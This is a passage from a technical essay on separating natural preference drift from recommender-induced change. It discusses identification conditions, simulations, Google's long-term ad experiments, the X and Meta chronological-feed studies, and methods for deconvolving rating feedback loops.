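The other way out is to add an outside signal to the input. The signal has to vary enough, and the usual condition is called persistent excitation. *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems* (2025) defines a signal $d_t$ as persistently exciting of order $n$ if

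$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{d}_t\, \mathbf{d}_t^\top\right] \succ 0, \qquad \mathbf{d}_t = (d_{t-1}, \dots, d_{t-n})^\top$$

The symbol $\succ 0$ means that the matrix is positive definite. Equivalently, a weighted sum of $n$ successive values is always zero only if all the weights are zero. A constant signal fails this test from order two upwards, because subtracting one value from the next always gives zero. A signal that goes up or down at each step by coin flip passes at every order. The paper proves that a probing signal of high enough order makes closed-loop data informative enough to identify a common family of linear models. On a platform, such a signal would amount to deliberately randomizing part of the slate.

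Feedback causes another difficulty even when slates vary. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) warns against treating closed-loop data as if there had been no feedback. A model fitted that way can miss the true system even with infinite data if it describes the noise wrongly. Suppose a news reader has an enthusiasm for crime stories that lasts a few days. On the first day she clicks on them, and the system puts more in her next slate. On the second day her interest is still high because the enthusiasm has not passed, but a model that treats each day's fluctuation as unrelated to the last will attribute her interest to the slate. It will then overestimate the recommender's influence.

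### Overlap between the old slates and the baseline's slates

In causal inference, the corresponding condition is called overlap. Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Causal Inference out of Control*, ask when an outsider can estimate a platform's effect on what people consume from observation alone, and they treat this as a problem of system identification. Let $z$ stand for everything in the past that influences both the platform's choice of slate and the user's later behaviour. Overlap then requires

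$$p(s \mid z) > 0 \quad \text{for every slate } s \text{ and every } z \text{ that occurs}$$

In other words, whatever has happened to a user so far, the platform might still show her any slate. A natural-drift baseline requires less. For a random-slate baseline, the logging policy must sometimes have shown random-looking slates to users in every state the forecast passes through. Neither version of the old system in the running example meets even this weaker condition. One only showed 0.9, and the other only showed 0.8 to users with a taste of 0.6.

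Cheng and colleagues expect platform logs to violate overlap often. Users' histories are long, so few users share the same one, and many algorithms compute the slate from the history with little or no randomness. They illustrate the problem with avocado sales in American regions between 2015 and 2018, treating price as the platform's action and sorting prices and quantities into two levels each. When they adjusted for one past value of sales, both high and low prices had followed every value that occurred. When they adjusted for nine past values, the data contained 145 different sales histories, and no high price had followed 73 of them, which made up 26% of the observations. Analysts usually adjust for more of the past as a precaution, but here that made the estimate impossible to compute.

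Alternatively, they propose using events outside the platform's control, such as a news story that changes what people watch. They prove that if such shocks occur at two successive steps, researchers can identify the platform's effect from the logs even if the platform never randomizes. The proof also requires that the platform's next action depend on both its own previous action and the user's latest behaviour.

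The running example shows why that last condition matters. Under the rule $s = u + 0.2$, a shock moves a user's taste and her slate together, so two users with the same taste still get the same slate. Suppose instead that the system averages $u + 0.2$ with the previous slate. One reader has a taste of 0.6 today and had a slate of 0.8 yesterday, so she gets 0.8 again. Another had a taste of 0.4 and a slate of 0.6 yesterday, but a political scandal has pushed her taste up to 0.6. Her slate today is the average of 0.8 and 0.6, which is 0.7. The first reader's taste then rises by 0.01 and the second's falls by 0.01. This difference of 0.02 comes from a difference of 0.1 in their slates, so $r = 0.02/0.1 = 0.2$.

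This works only if the scandal has no other effect. The theorem assumes that shocks at different times are independent, but a real scandal may hold people's interest for weeks, and that interest would look like an effect of the slate. The theorem also assumes that a user's next state depends only on her latest state and slate. It applies to consumption, which the platform can observe, whereas a natural-drift baseline has to describe preferences. Cheng and colleagues tested their assumptions on the avocado data and synthetic data, but not on logs from a recommender system.

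Other causal methods do not need overlap because they make a stronger assumption. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (Krauth, Wang and Jordan, 2022) corrects the bias that arises because past ratings determine later recommendations. It does this by reweighting the training data, and the method works even on platforms that never recommend the same item to a user twice. But the method assumes that fixed true preferences underlie all of a user's ratings, so it cannot estimate preference change, whether natural or induced.

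### The simulation by Carroll and colleagues

In the 2022 paper, Carroll and colleagues tested their preference-dynamics model on simulated users because nobody can check predicted preferences against real people's true preferences.

Preferences and items are directions on a circle, divided into 36 steps of ten degrees. The closer an item is to a user's preference, the more it engages her. All users start near 130°. They are more likely to pick items that engage them, and they do so most consistently when their preferences are near 270°, with a smaller peak near 80°. More consistent users pick better matches and so produce more engagement, which gives a system that optimizes for long-term engagement an incentive to move users' preferences to 270°.

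After each slate, a user expects future slates to contain even more of whatever was most common in this one. She then tends to adopt preferences that would make her enjoy those expected slates more. The team adapted this rule for changing preferences from an economic theory of chosen preferences. Most users drift towards 80° under random slates, but policies that maximize engagement draw them towards 270°.

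The team used 7,500 of the 10,000 ten-step histories in the logs for training and the rest for validation. In half of the histories, the system picked each slate uniformly at random from a fixed set of types, each concentrated on one part of the circle. In the other half, it showed the random recommender's slate 80% of the time and otherwise picked from the same set.

These data are very favourable for learning natural drift. The choice of slate did not depend on the user in either half, so the slates varied independently of her state by design. About 40% of all logged slates were exactly what the random recommender would have shown. If the system made a fresh draw at each step, about 540 of the 10,000 histories should by chance contain only such slates ($5{,}000 \times 0.8^{10} \approx 537$). The logs contained hundreds of histories that looked just like the random recommender's, although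 the paper is right that the model had no training data for that policy as a whole.

The learned model is a small transformer, the type of neural network that underlies most language models. It takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a probability distribution over her next preferences. Training compares the choices this distribution implies with the choices she made. The team gave the model the true choice rule for this comparison, though training also worked with a somewhat wrong version. The model predicted the next step almost as well as a calculation that used the true dynamics. The paper notes that different beliefs about preferences can imply the same choices, so choice data may not identify preferences even at a single moment, although this caused no trouble in the experiment.

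The team then trained recommender policies with and without the penalty. The myopic policies optimize only for the next step, and the long-horizon ones for the whole interaction. The scores below use the true dynamics for both training and evaluation. As before, $G_{\text{now}}$, $G_{\text{init}}$ and $G_{\text{rnd}}$ score the chosen items by current preferences, initial preferences and preferences after natural drift. (The published sums differ slightly from the sums of the rounded scores.)

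| Policy | $G_{\text{now}}$ | $G_{\text{init}}$ | $G_{\text{rnd}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalized | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalized | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon policy gets the most engagement, but it does so by serving items that its users would on balance have disliked after natural drift. Adding the penalty makes it serve items that suit all three versions of the user. The paper calls the loss of engagement slight, though it is about 30%.

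Because a real platform would not have the true dynamics, the team also trained long-horizon policies on users simulated by the learned model, and used that model to score all the long-horizon policies. Each cell in the next table gives the true score, then the learned model's estimate.

| Long-horizon policy | Trained with | $G_{\text{now}}$ | $G_{\text{init}}$ | $G_{\text{rnd}}$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
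| No penalty | True dynamics | 7.49 / 5.58 | −0.08 / 1.28 | −1.09 / 2.05 | 6.33 / 8.91 |
| No penalty | Learned model | 6.40 / 6.49 | −1.24 / −0.80 | −1.83 / 1.48 | 3.36 / 7.17 |
| Penalized | True dynamics | 5.28 / 5.42 | 6.21 / 5.57 | 4.57 / 3.88 | 16.05 / 14.87 |
| Penalized | Learned model | 5.48 / 5.78 | 5.61 / 4.94 | 4.43 / 4.41 | 15.52 / 15.15 |

The learned model reverses the order of the two penalized policies, whose true scores are close, but it correctly ranks both above the two unpenalized ones. A platform could therefore use it to choose correctly between a penalized and an unpenalized policy. Training on the learned model also worked well. The resulting penalized policy has a true score of 15.52, close to the 16.05 possible with the true dynamics.

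But the model greatly overestimates the total scores of the unpenalized policies. Its estimate for the first is 8.91, compared with a true total of 6.33, and its estimate for the second is more than double the true total. The largest errors are in $G_{\text{rnd}}$, the score that depends on natural drift, and both estimates of it have the wrong sign. For the first policy, the true distance $D$ from natural drift ($G_{\text{now}} - G_{\text{rnd}}$) is 8.58, but the learned model's estimate is 3.53. A penalty based on that estimate would be less than half as large as it should be.

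The paper does not explain this error. One possible reason is that the unpenalized policies move users to a part of the circle that few users in the logs reached, so the model had little data to learn from there. Contamination by an earlier engagement-optimizing system cannot be the reason, because the logs contained no such system.

### Whether varied past policies are enough

Carroll and colleagues hope that past policies in real logs are diverse enough to separate natural from induced change. Results from control engineering give this hope some support, since even two fully personalized policies can be enough in a simple case, but the policies have to differ in the right way.

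The value of logs from several policies depends on how differently those policies treat the same user. A platform may have run dozens of policies, but if it selected all of them for engagement, they may have shown her much the same things. Suppose the old systems in the running example used values of $s$ between 0.85 and 0.95. With enough data, the engineer can estimate how tastes respond to slates within that range. A baseline with random slates might need the response at $s = 0.3$, which is below the logged range by more than five times that range's width. The extrapolation works in the example only because the true rule is a straight line, and the logs can't confirm that it stays straight that far out.

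The reason users get different slates also matters. Some get them because they chose different settings, and these users may have differed to begin with. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (2021) discusses studies that compare such users, for instance people who kept personalized advertising on and people who turned it off.

Suppose the readers with $s = 0.5$ chose a calmer feed, and their natural resting point is 0.2 instead of 0.3. Their line is then $0.12 - 0.3u$. If the engineer assumes the two groups are alike, he or she will estimate $r$ at 0.225 and the natural resting point at 0.1. The ten-step forecast for a user at 0.7 falls from 0.44 to 0.38, so using this baseline penalizes the new system too heavily. If the readers of the calmer feed had a higher natural resting point than the others, the error would go the other way. Comparing periods before and after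 a policy change avoids self-selection, but an election or a war in one of the periods can cause the same kind of error.

The 2022 experiment does not settle how much this matters, because Carroll and colleagues used the same logs throughout, and those logs came from policies that ignored the user. A more demanding test would train the same model only on logs from the myopic and long-horizon engagement policies, then compare its forecast of natural drift with the truth. One result in their appendix suggests that it may matter. The model did somewhat worse at predicting how individual users would have developed under the random recommender, starting from estimates of their initial preferences, than at its other tasks, and the team attributes this partly to the change of policy. Dean and Morgenstern give conditions under which one can recover initial preferences exactly, but their method requires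 knowing the rule by which preferences change, which one cannot identify from these logs.

Varied slates also cannot fully identify a baseline with no recommender at all, because everyone in the logs was using the feed. Suppose that having the feed raises a user's taste for sensational news by a constant 0.02 per step, whatever is on the slate, perhaps because scrolling itself makes her restless. The total change would then be

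$$k\,(m - u) + r\,(s - u) + 0.02$$

With $k = 0.1$ and $r = 0.2$, a natural resting point of 0.1 plus this constant effect produces the same logs as a resting point of 0.3 without it. This holds for every possible slate, so the engineer could not distinguish the two cases even with perfectly random slates. Random slates would still give a correct random-slate baseline, because that baseline also describes users who have the feed. To learn how tastes change without a feed, the engineer needs to observe people who are not using one.

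## Experiments that show whether past influence persists

An experiment can test whether a feed's past influence on people lasts, even though logs from the feed cannot show how they would have changed without it. Researchers randomly assign users to one of two recommenders for a while, then give everyone the same one. Random assignment made the groups alike at the start, and they now get the same treatment, so any remaining difference between them comes from their histories.

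In the running example, let $u$ be the taste of a user in one group and $v$ the taste of a user in the other. If both now get the same slates, subtracting one user's rule of change from the other's gives

$$u_{t+1} - v_{t+1} = 0.7\,(u_t - v_t)$$

The gap shrinks by 30% at every step, with 10 percentage points due to natural drift and 20 to the pull of the shared slates. About half of it remains after two steps and 3% after ten. If real users behaved like this, a platform could remove most of an old system's influence by showing everyone neutral slates for a short time.

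### How Google measured lasting changes in users

Google's search-ads engineers developed this kind of measurement to find out whether people who see poor ads learn to ignore ads in general. In *Focus on the Long-Term*, Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) call this "ads blindness". They use "ads sightedness" for the opposite change, in which people become more willing to click after seeing good ads.

An ordinary A/B test, which gives one group the current system (A) and another group a changed one (B), can't isolate such learning. On any given day, the two groups click differently partly because they are looking at different ads and partly because of what they have learned from earlier ones. The immediate effect is often much larger, and it varies with the season and with other updates to the system. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, report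 that they found it basically impossible to correct for these variations with a model, so they changed the experiment instead:

1. In a pre-period, both groups get A, and the engineers check that the groups behave alike.
2. In the treatment period, which usually lasts about three months, one group stays on A and the other gets B.
3. In the post-period, both groups get A again. The groups now see ads from the same system, so a difference in how often they click must come from the preceding months.

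This design gives the engineers no results until the treatment ends. Their second design, called cookie-cookie-day, gives results during the treatment. A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a browser, and Google's experiments use cookies to stand for users. One group of cookies gets B every day. Each day, the system also picks a new random group from a large pool that otherwise gets A, and gives it B for that day only. Both groups get B that day, but one has had it for weeks and the other has had almost nothing but A. Comparing them each day shows how users' learning develops over time.

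The team followed ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. After each change, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level along a roughly exponential curve, and one learning rate fitted all ten curves reasonably well. Tastes in the running example approach their resting point in the same way. The effects were large enough to matter commercially, and Google changed its ad auction in 2011 to account for them. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

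In *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn that unstable cookies, survivorship bias and selection bias can produce what looks like a long-term effect in long experiments. For instance, people who delete their cookies drop out of the data, and those who never delete them may be unusual. Hohnhold and colleagues doubt that such biases explain their results, because the quality of the ads people had seen predicted how their clicking would change. It is hard to see why ad quality would predict a fault in the cookies.

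Later work has made better use of the data. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value in A/B Testing*, consider experiments that users enter at different times. Let $T_j^t$ be the average outcome on day $t$ for treated users who entered on day $j$. The cookie-cookie-day estimate of what users have learned after $t$ days is

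$$T_0^t - T_t^t$$

which compares users from the first day with users who have just arrived. But users who entered on day $k$ also reach $t$ days of exposure, on day $t + k$, so $T_k^{t+k} - T_{t+k}^{t+k}$ estimates the same thing. The team averages all such estimates, giving more weight to the more precise ones. To test the method, they took 14 days of click records from 41,768 users and added artificial effects. The resulting confidence intervals were half as wide as those from the cookie-cookie-day method. They then fit an exponential curve to the estimated treatment effect and take the level where it flattens out as the long-term effect.

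The same paper shows why researchers need to track people who leave. In one set of simulations, extra ads on a streaming service at first raised clicks but also drove users away. The long-run effect per remaining user was close to zero (0.02), while the expected future value of all users fell by 0.70. In a study of preferences, an influence could similarly appear to have faded because the people it changed most had left the platform.

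### The gap between two histories

Google's designs measure the effect of one history relative to another. This is enough to choose between A and B, but a natural-drift baseline requires the effect relative to no influence at all.

Suppose the platform in the running example normally shows slates with $s = 0.5$, and its users have settled at a taste of 0.43. It shows a random half of them slates with $s = 0.9$ for ten steps, then returns that half to $s = 0.5$.

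| Steps after the return | Taste of users who had $s = 0.9$ | Taste of users always on $s = 0.5$ | Gap between the groups | Second group's distance from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.01 | 0.13 |

After ten steps, only the extra influence of the more sensational slates has gone, but the experimenters would conclude that all the influence had washed out. Both groups are still about 0.13 above the natural resting point, and they will stay there as long as the platform shows them the same slates. If the platform had compared two designs that both used $s = 0.9$, the gap would have been zero throughout, with every user 0.40 above the natural resting point.

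Subtracting one user's rule from the other's cancels the natural resting point, so measuring the gap alone cannot reveal it. Directly measuring the distance from an uninfluenced state would require one of the two histories to be free of recommender influence. A long-running holdout group is one attempt to provide such a history.

### When the recommender also adapts to the user

Two groups given the same recommender can still see different slates, because a personalized system chooses slates based on each user's history. Munro, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Estimation of User Learning in Personalized Systems*, show that this biases the cookie-cookie-day estimate of user learning, because part of the measured difference comes from the system having learned about the users. They propose experiments that also intervene in the personalization to separate the two effects.

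Suppose the platform puts both groups on the personalized rule $s = u + 0.2$ after the treatment period. As before, this rule adds the same 0.04 to everyone's taste at each step, so it doesn't bring the groups together. Only natural drift closes the gap, multiplying it by 0.9 at each step. After ten steps, 0.09 of the original 0.26 is left, compared with 0.01 when both groups got identical slates. An engineer who assumed the slates were identical would conclude that tastes barely respond to anything.

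Running both versions of the experiment, though, lets the engineer separate $k$ from $r$. The gap closes by 0.3 per step with identical slates, which is $k + r$, and by 0.1 per step with personalized ones, which is $k$ alone. The recommender's pull $r$ is therefore 0.2, which the engineer could not have learned from the old system's logs. Since users on $s = 0.5$ settle at 0.43, the engineer can then calculate that the natural resting point is 0.3.

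That last step goes beyond what the experiment measured. It relies on the assumptions that the straight-line rule still holds in conditions nobody has tried and that the platform influences taste only through the slate. An experiment on the social network X gives a reason to doubt the second assumption.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, the default, reordered and hid some of those posts and added others from accounts the user did not follow. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) used this choice to run an experiment without X's cooperation. They recruited active US users through the polling company YouGov, randomly assigned each to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it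 for about seven weeks that summer. In all, 4,965 people completed the final survey.

Of these, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one. The team analysed the two groups separately, so the study amounts to two experiments. The first compares chronological-feed users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off. The second compares algorithmic-feed users who switched it off with those who kept it on. The table gives the estimated effects in standard deviations.

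| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | 0.140 | −0.055 |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.111 | 0.035 |
| Belief that the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable | 0.083 | 0.000 |
| Pro-Kremlin attitudes on the war in Ukraine | 0.123 | 0.007 |
| Index of all policy and news attitudes | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 | 0.002 |

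Switching the algorithm on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome in the table except the last. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them. Neither switch changed people's party allegiance or their affective polarization, which means hostility towards the other party's supporters. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions on current issues.

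Switching on the algorithmic feed had small effects by the usual conventions. About 25% of those who switched thought the investigations into Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, pointed out in *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) that these shifts emerged after only seven weeks, whereas people have used algorithmic feeds for years. She also said the team had not expected the effects to be so one-sided.

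The switching-off part of the study had three times as many people as the switching-on part, so a lack of data can't explain why switching off had no detectable effect. The reported estimate for the overall index implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06, which rules out a reversal as large as the 0.12 shift from switching on.

Among participants who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, 89% were on the feed the team had assigned. In the full sample, 85% said they had complied always or most of the time. The main estimates compare people by assigned feed, whether or not they complied, and estimates for compliers alone are very similar. People asked to switch feeds were slightly more likely to drop out (22.7% against 20.9%), but the conclusions held when the team bounded the possible effect of dropout.

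### The accounts people went on following

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The browser extension captured the first 100 posts each participant would see in each feed. Conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, and liberal posts were about 3% more common. Posts by political activists were 27% more common, while posts by news organizations were 58% less common.

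People who switched the algorithm on started following more conservative activists, but the number of liberal accounts they followed did not increase. People who switched it off kept following the same kinds of accounts as before, so their chronological feed still showed posts from accounts the algorithm may have introduced to them years earlier.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from a comparison like Google's post-period. At the end of the study, the team looked at what everyone who had started on the chronological feed would see in that feed, including those who had since spent seven weeks with the algorithm. The feed setting was therefore the same for everyone, and random assignment had determined who used the algorithm. Posts by conservative accounts were 60% more common in the chronological feeds of people who had used the algorithm than in those of people who had not. The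 same comparison before the experiment showed no such difference, as one would expect if the algorithm caused it.

This evidence comes from small subsamples, though. Only 599 people ran the extension at the end, and the data on whom people followed include 556 people who started on the chronological feed. There is no comparable test for political attitudes, because nobody was randomly given the algorithm for seven weeks, then moved back to the chronological feed and surveyed again some weeks later. The claim that the algorithm's effect on opinions outlasts its use is an inference from the lack of change among people who had used it for a long time. Celia Díaz Catalán, an outside researcher, noted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that nobody yet knows whether the effect persists, grows or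 fades in the long term.

The comparison between switching on and switching off is also weaker than the comparisons within each group, because people chose their original feed. Those who started with the chronological feed were older on average, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for hard news. The asymmetry remained when the team reweighted each group to resemble the other on such characteristics. But people who look for a chronological feed may also differ in other ways. For example, they may want more control over what they see, and may react differently to the same posts. Gauthier and colleagues accept that such differences could contribute to the asymmetry.

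The users who started on the chronological feed may also have already been influenced by the algorithm. The algorithmic feed was the default, so many had probably used it before switching away. If so, the 0.12 partly measures the effect of returning to the algorithm. A first encounter might have a larger effect, since returning users may already follow some of the accounts the algorithm promotes. It might also have a smaller effect, if people with little experience of X pay less attention to its political content. The study doesn't include people new to X, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

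### Why a chronological feed can give a false baseline

A chronological feed is an obvious choice for a natural-drift baseline, since it has no ranking algorithm and most users understand it. Suppose a designer ran only the part of the X experiment that switched the algorithm off. The designer would move a random half of long-time users to the chronological feed and treat their opinions after seven weeks as natural. Those opinions would be almost the same as the opinions of people who kept the algorithm. The designer would conclude that the algorithm does not influence opinions, and a penalty based on this baseline would be close to zero.

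Random assignment does not prevent this mistake, because it makes the two halves alike, including in the years they have already spent with the algorithm and the accounts they followed during that time. If those accounts sustain the algorithm's influence, the chronological half is still affected by it, and its opinions look natural only because they have stopped changing.

The running example cannot reproduce this result in its present form. Under its rule, after $n$ steps, the difference between people who switch feeds and people who stay is

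$$\tfrac{2}{3}\,(1 - 0.7^n)\,(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})$$

whatever their taste was at the start. If switching off simply reversed the change in slates, its effect on taste would be exactly as large as the effect of switching on, in the opposite direction. It would also take the same time, so one could not explain the asymmetry by saying that seven weeks was too short.

The missing quantity is one that the recommender changes and that stays changed after the recommender is gone. Let $f$ be the sensational share of posts from the accounts a user follows. A chronological feed then shows her a slate with $s = f$. Suppose $f$ is 0.3 for someone who has never used the algorithm, and years of slates with $s = 0.9$ have raised it to 0.8 for someone who has.

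| Change of feed | Slate before and after | Taste before | Taste after ten steps | Change in taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switching on, never exposed | 0.3 → 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.69 | +0.39 |
| Switching off, exposed for years | 0.9 → 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 | −0.06 |

The asymmetry now appears even though tastes are as flexible as before. The long-exposed user eventually settles at 0.63 on the chronological feed. If the engineer records that as her natural taste, the baseline is 0.33 too high, and waiting longer will not correct it unless she unfollows some of those accounts. A better preference-dynamics model would treat $f$ as part of the user's state, alongside her taste. The engineer would also have to predict which accounts she would have followed without the recommender, which is as hard to observe as her natural taste.

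Influence could also persist without the effect of followed accounts. In Dean and Morgenstern's model, nothing pulls preferences back once recommendations stop, so influence outlasts the system that caused it. If followed accounts maintain the influence, a platform could weaken it by showing long-time users posts from a fresh set of accounts. That would not be enough if people's opinions themselves no longer return to where they were.

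Experiments that take people off social media give some support to the first explanation, because people who leave a platform no longer see the accounts they followed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation before the 2020 US election reduced reported net votes for Trump, though the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance. But people who leave Facebook also stop seeing ads, comments and the feed, so these studies do not isolate the effect of followed accounts.

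### The 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X study, the best-known evidence on chronological feeds suggested that algorithms had little political effect. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithm to a chronological feed during the 2020 US election. The researchers worked with Meta, which owns both platforms. Over three months, they found no significant change in issue polarization, affective polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

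People given the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms, and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. According to Tech Policy Press' *A primer on the Meta 2020 US election research studies*, the researchers had predicted that the chronological feed would reduce polarization.

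The X study suggests another reading of this result. The Facebook and Instagram participants were existing users, recruited through invitations at the top of their feeds, and the experiment switched the algorithm off without switching it on for anyone. If years of algorithmic recommendations had influenced which accounts and pages people followed, the chronological feed would have kept showing them posts from those sources. Removing the algorithm would then have shown no effect, even if adding it had once had a considerable one.

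This reading is plausible, but the Meta data do not test it, and other differences between the studies could explain the result. X has an unusually political user base, and its algorithm may promote different content from Meta's. The Meta study took place during a presidential campaign, when people hear about politics from many sources, so a change in one feed may matter less.

The choice of outcomes matters even more. On X, affective polarization did not change when people switched the algorithm on, so lasting influence isn't needed to explain why it did not change when Meta's users switched the algorithm off. The X study found effects on policy priorities and on opinions about particular news events, such as the Trump investigations. A lasting influence on such opinions could exist on Facebook without appearing in measures of polarization or political knowledge. The changes in content may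 also have had opposing effects, for instance if less incivility calmed people while more untrustworthy political content agitated them.

People who have used an algorithm for years can still be influenced further. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) ran a ten-day experiment with 1,256 X users during the 2024 presidential campaign. They used a language model to identify posts that expressed partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes, then moved those posts up or down in participants' feeds. This changed affective polarization, which had stayed the same in both chronological-feed experiments. Existing users' feelings can therefore change within days when a feed changes the posts that affect those feelings. A chronological feed may leave many of those posts in place, or replace them with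 others that have a similar effect.

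## Finding traces of past influence in existing data

Sometimes researchers can't run a new experiment, for instance because the platform has retired the old system or because they have only a published dataset. They must then look for signs of earlier influence in the existing records. Several explanations can fit the same logs equally well, so every such method has to assume something about what influence looks like.

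### Separating recommended ratings from genuine ones

In *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017) start from a single table of ratings, with a row for each user and a column for each item. They use no dates or records of what the site recommended. Their method estimates what the table would have contained without the recommender, and which ratings the recommender probably caused. They concede that this is impossible without strong assumptions, because any single rating could just as well be genuine.

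Their model of the feedback is

$$R_{\text{obs}} = R_{\text{true}} + H \odot (R_{\text{obs}}\, S)$$

$S$ holds the similarity between every pair of items, calculated from users' ratings, so $R_{\text{obs}}S$ is what a simple recommender would predict for each user and item. $H$ has a 1 wherever a user followed a recommendation and agreed with it, and a 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. The resulting ratings become part of $R_{\text{obs}}$ and influence later recommendations.

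Nobody could learn $H$ without interviewing the users, so the team replaces it with a single probability, $\alpha$. They also assume that each user's average rating and the overall size of each item's ratings are about the same with and without the recommender, and that the feedback is too weak to take over. They subtract each user's average and scale each item's column to length one, marking the result with a hat. The model then becomes

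$$\hat R_{\text{obs}} = \hat R_{\text{true}}\,(I + \alpha A + \alpha^2 A^2 + \dots) = \hat R_{\text{true}}\,(I - \alpha A)^{-1}, \qquad A = \hat R_{\text{true}}^\top \hat R_{\text{true}}$$

where each further term is one more trip around the loop.

A standard technique, singular value decomposition, breaks a table like this into separate patterns, such as a tendency for the same people to like all war films. The strength of each pattern is its singular value, $\sigma$. In this model, feedback leaves the patterns as they are and makes them stronger, with $\sigma^{\text{obs}} = \sigma^{\text{true}} / (1 - \alpha (\sigma^{\text{true}})^2)$. Solving for the true value gives the correction:

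$$\sigma^{\text{true}} = \frac{-1}{2\alpha\sigma^{\text{obs}}} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{4\alpha^2(\sigma^{\text{obs}})^2} + \frac{1}{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, an observed strength of 0.1 stays at about 0.10, but 1 shrinks to 0.62 and 5 to 0.90. The correction therefore barely changes weak patterns and greatly reduces strong ones. Recombining the patterns with their new strengths gives the estimated true ratings.

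To score individual ratings, the team plots each item's corrected ratings against the observed ones. Without feedback, they expect the points to lie on a straight line. They fit a line using a method that ignores outliers, rotate the plot so that the line is vertical, and put both axes on the same scale. A rating at distance $x$ from the line and position $y$ along it scores $\sqrt{x^2 - y^2}$ if $x$ is larger than $y$, and zero otherwise. A dataset's score is the share of its ratings that score above zero.

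The first test used 1,000 simulated users and 100 items. An item-similarity recommender ran for ten rounds, and users accepted some of its top ten suggestions each round. The method was good at identifying the ratings that came from recommendations, and the overall score rose with the recommender's true effect. But the simulation used the type of recommender that the method assumes. The simulated users also mostly agreed about which items were better, and differed mainly in how generously and how sharply they rated. The simulation had no groups with shared tastes, such as horror fans or opera lovers, which would create strong patterns even without a recommender.

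The team then applied the method to real datasets, with $\alpha = 1$ throughout because this separates the ratings most sharply.

| Dataset | Known feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jester (jokes, two versions) | No recommender | 0.04–0.05 |
| MusicLab, download counts hidden | No recommender | 0.11 |
| MusicLab, download counts shown | Popularity visible to users | 0.15 |
| Fine Foods reviews | Not known | 0.12 |
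| Wine and beer reviews (three sites) | Not known | 0.15–0.22 |
| Netflix | Recommender | 0.27 |
| MovieLens (three versions) | Recommender | 0.28–0.38 |

The datasets with recommenders score highest, as expected. The MusicLab pair is the most informative comparison, because both groups of about 7,000 listeners had 48 songs to rate and differed mainly in whether they saw the download counts. But the group without counts scored more than twice as high as the Jester users, although neither had a recommender. A score of 0.11 can therefore occur without the assumed kind of feedback, and the Netflix score doesn't show that its recommender caused 27% of the ratings.

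Sinha and colleagues were surprised that reviews of alcohol scored higher than reviews of food. They suggest that features such as the age of a wine or the strength of a beer affect many people's ratings in the same way. If so, the method is detecting shared taste rather than the recommender's influence. The same doubt applies to their finding that Indian films score high on Netflix. They had predicted this because immigrants might use the recommender to find films from home, but an audience that likes Indian films would rate them alike however it found them.

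The method has a more basic problem as a way to get a natural-drift baseline. Like several corrections described earlier, it treats true ratings as fixed, so it cannot represent a change in taste. Its assumption about the overall size of ratings also implies that the level did not change, but the old system's whole effect was to raise that level from 0.3 to 0.7.

### How MovieLens influenced its own ratings

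MovieLens, a film recommendation site run by the research group GroupLens, has the highest scores in the table. In *Our Model Achieves Excellent Performance on MovieLens* (2023), Fan, Ji and colleagues worked out from the site's design how it collects ratings, then measured how much the order of the ratings matters to models trained on them.

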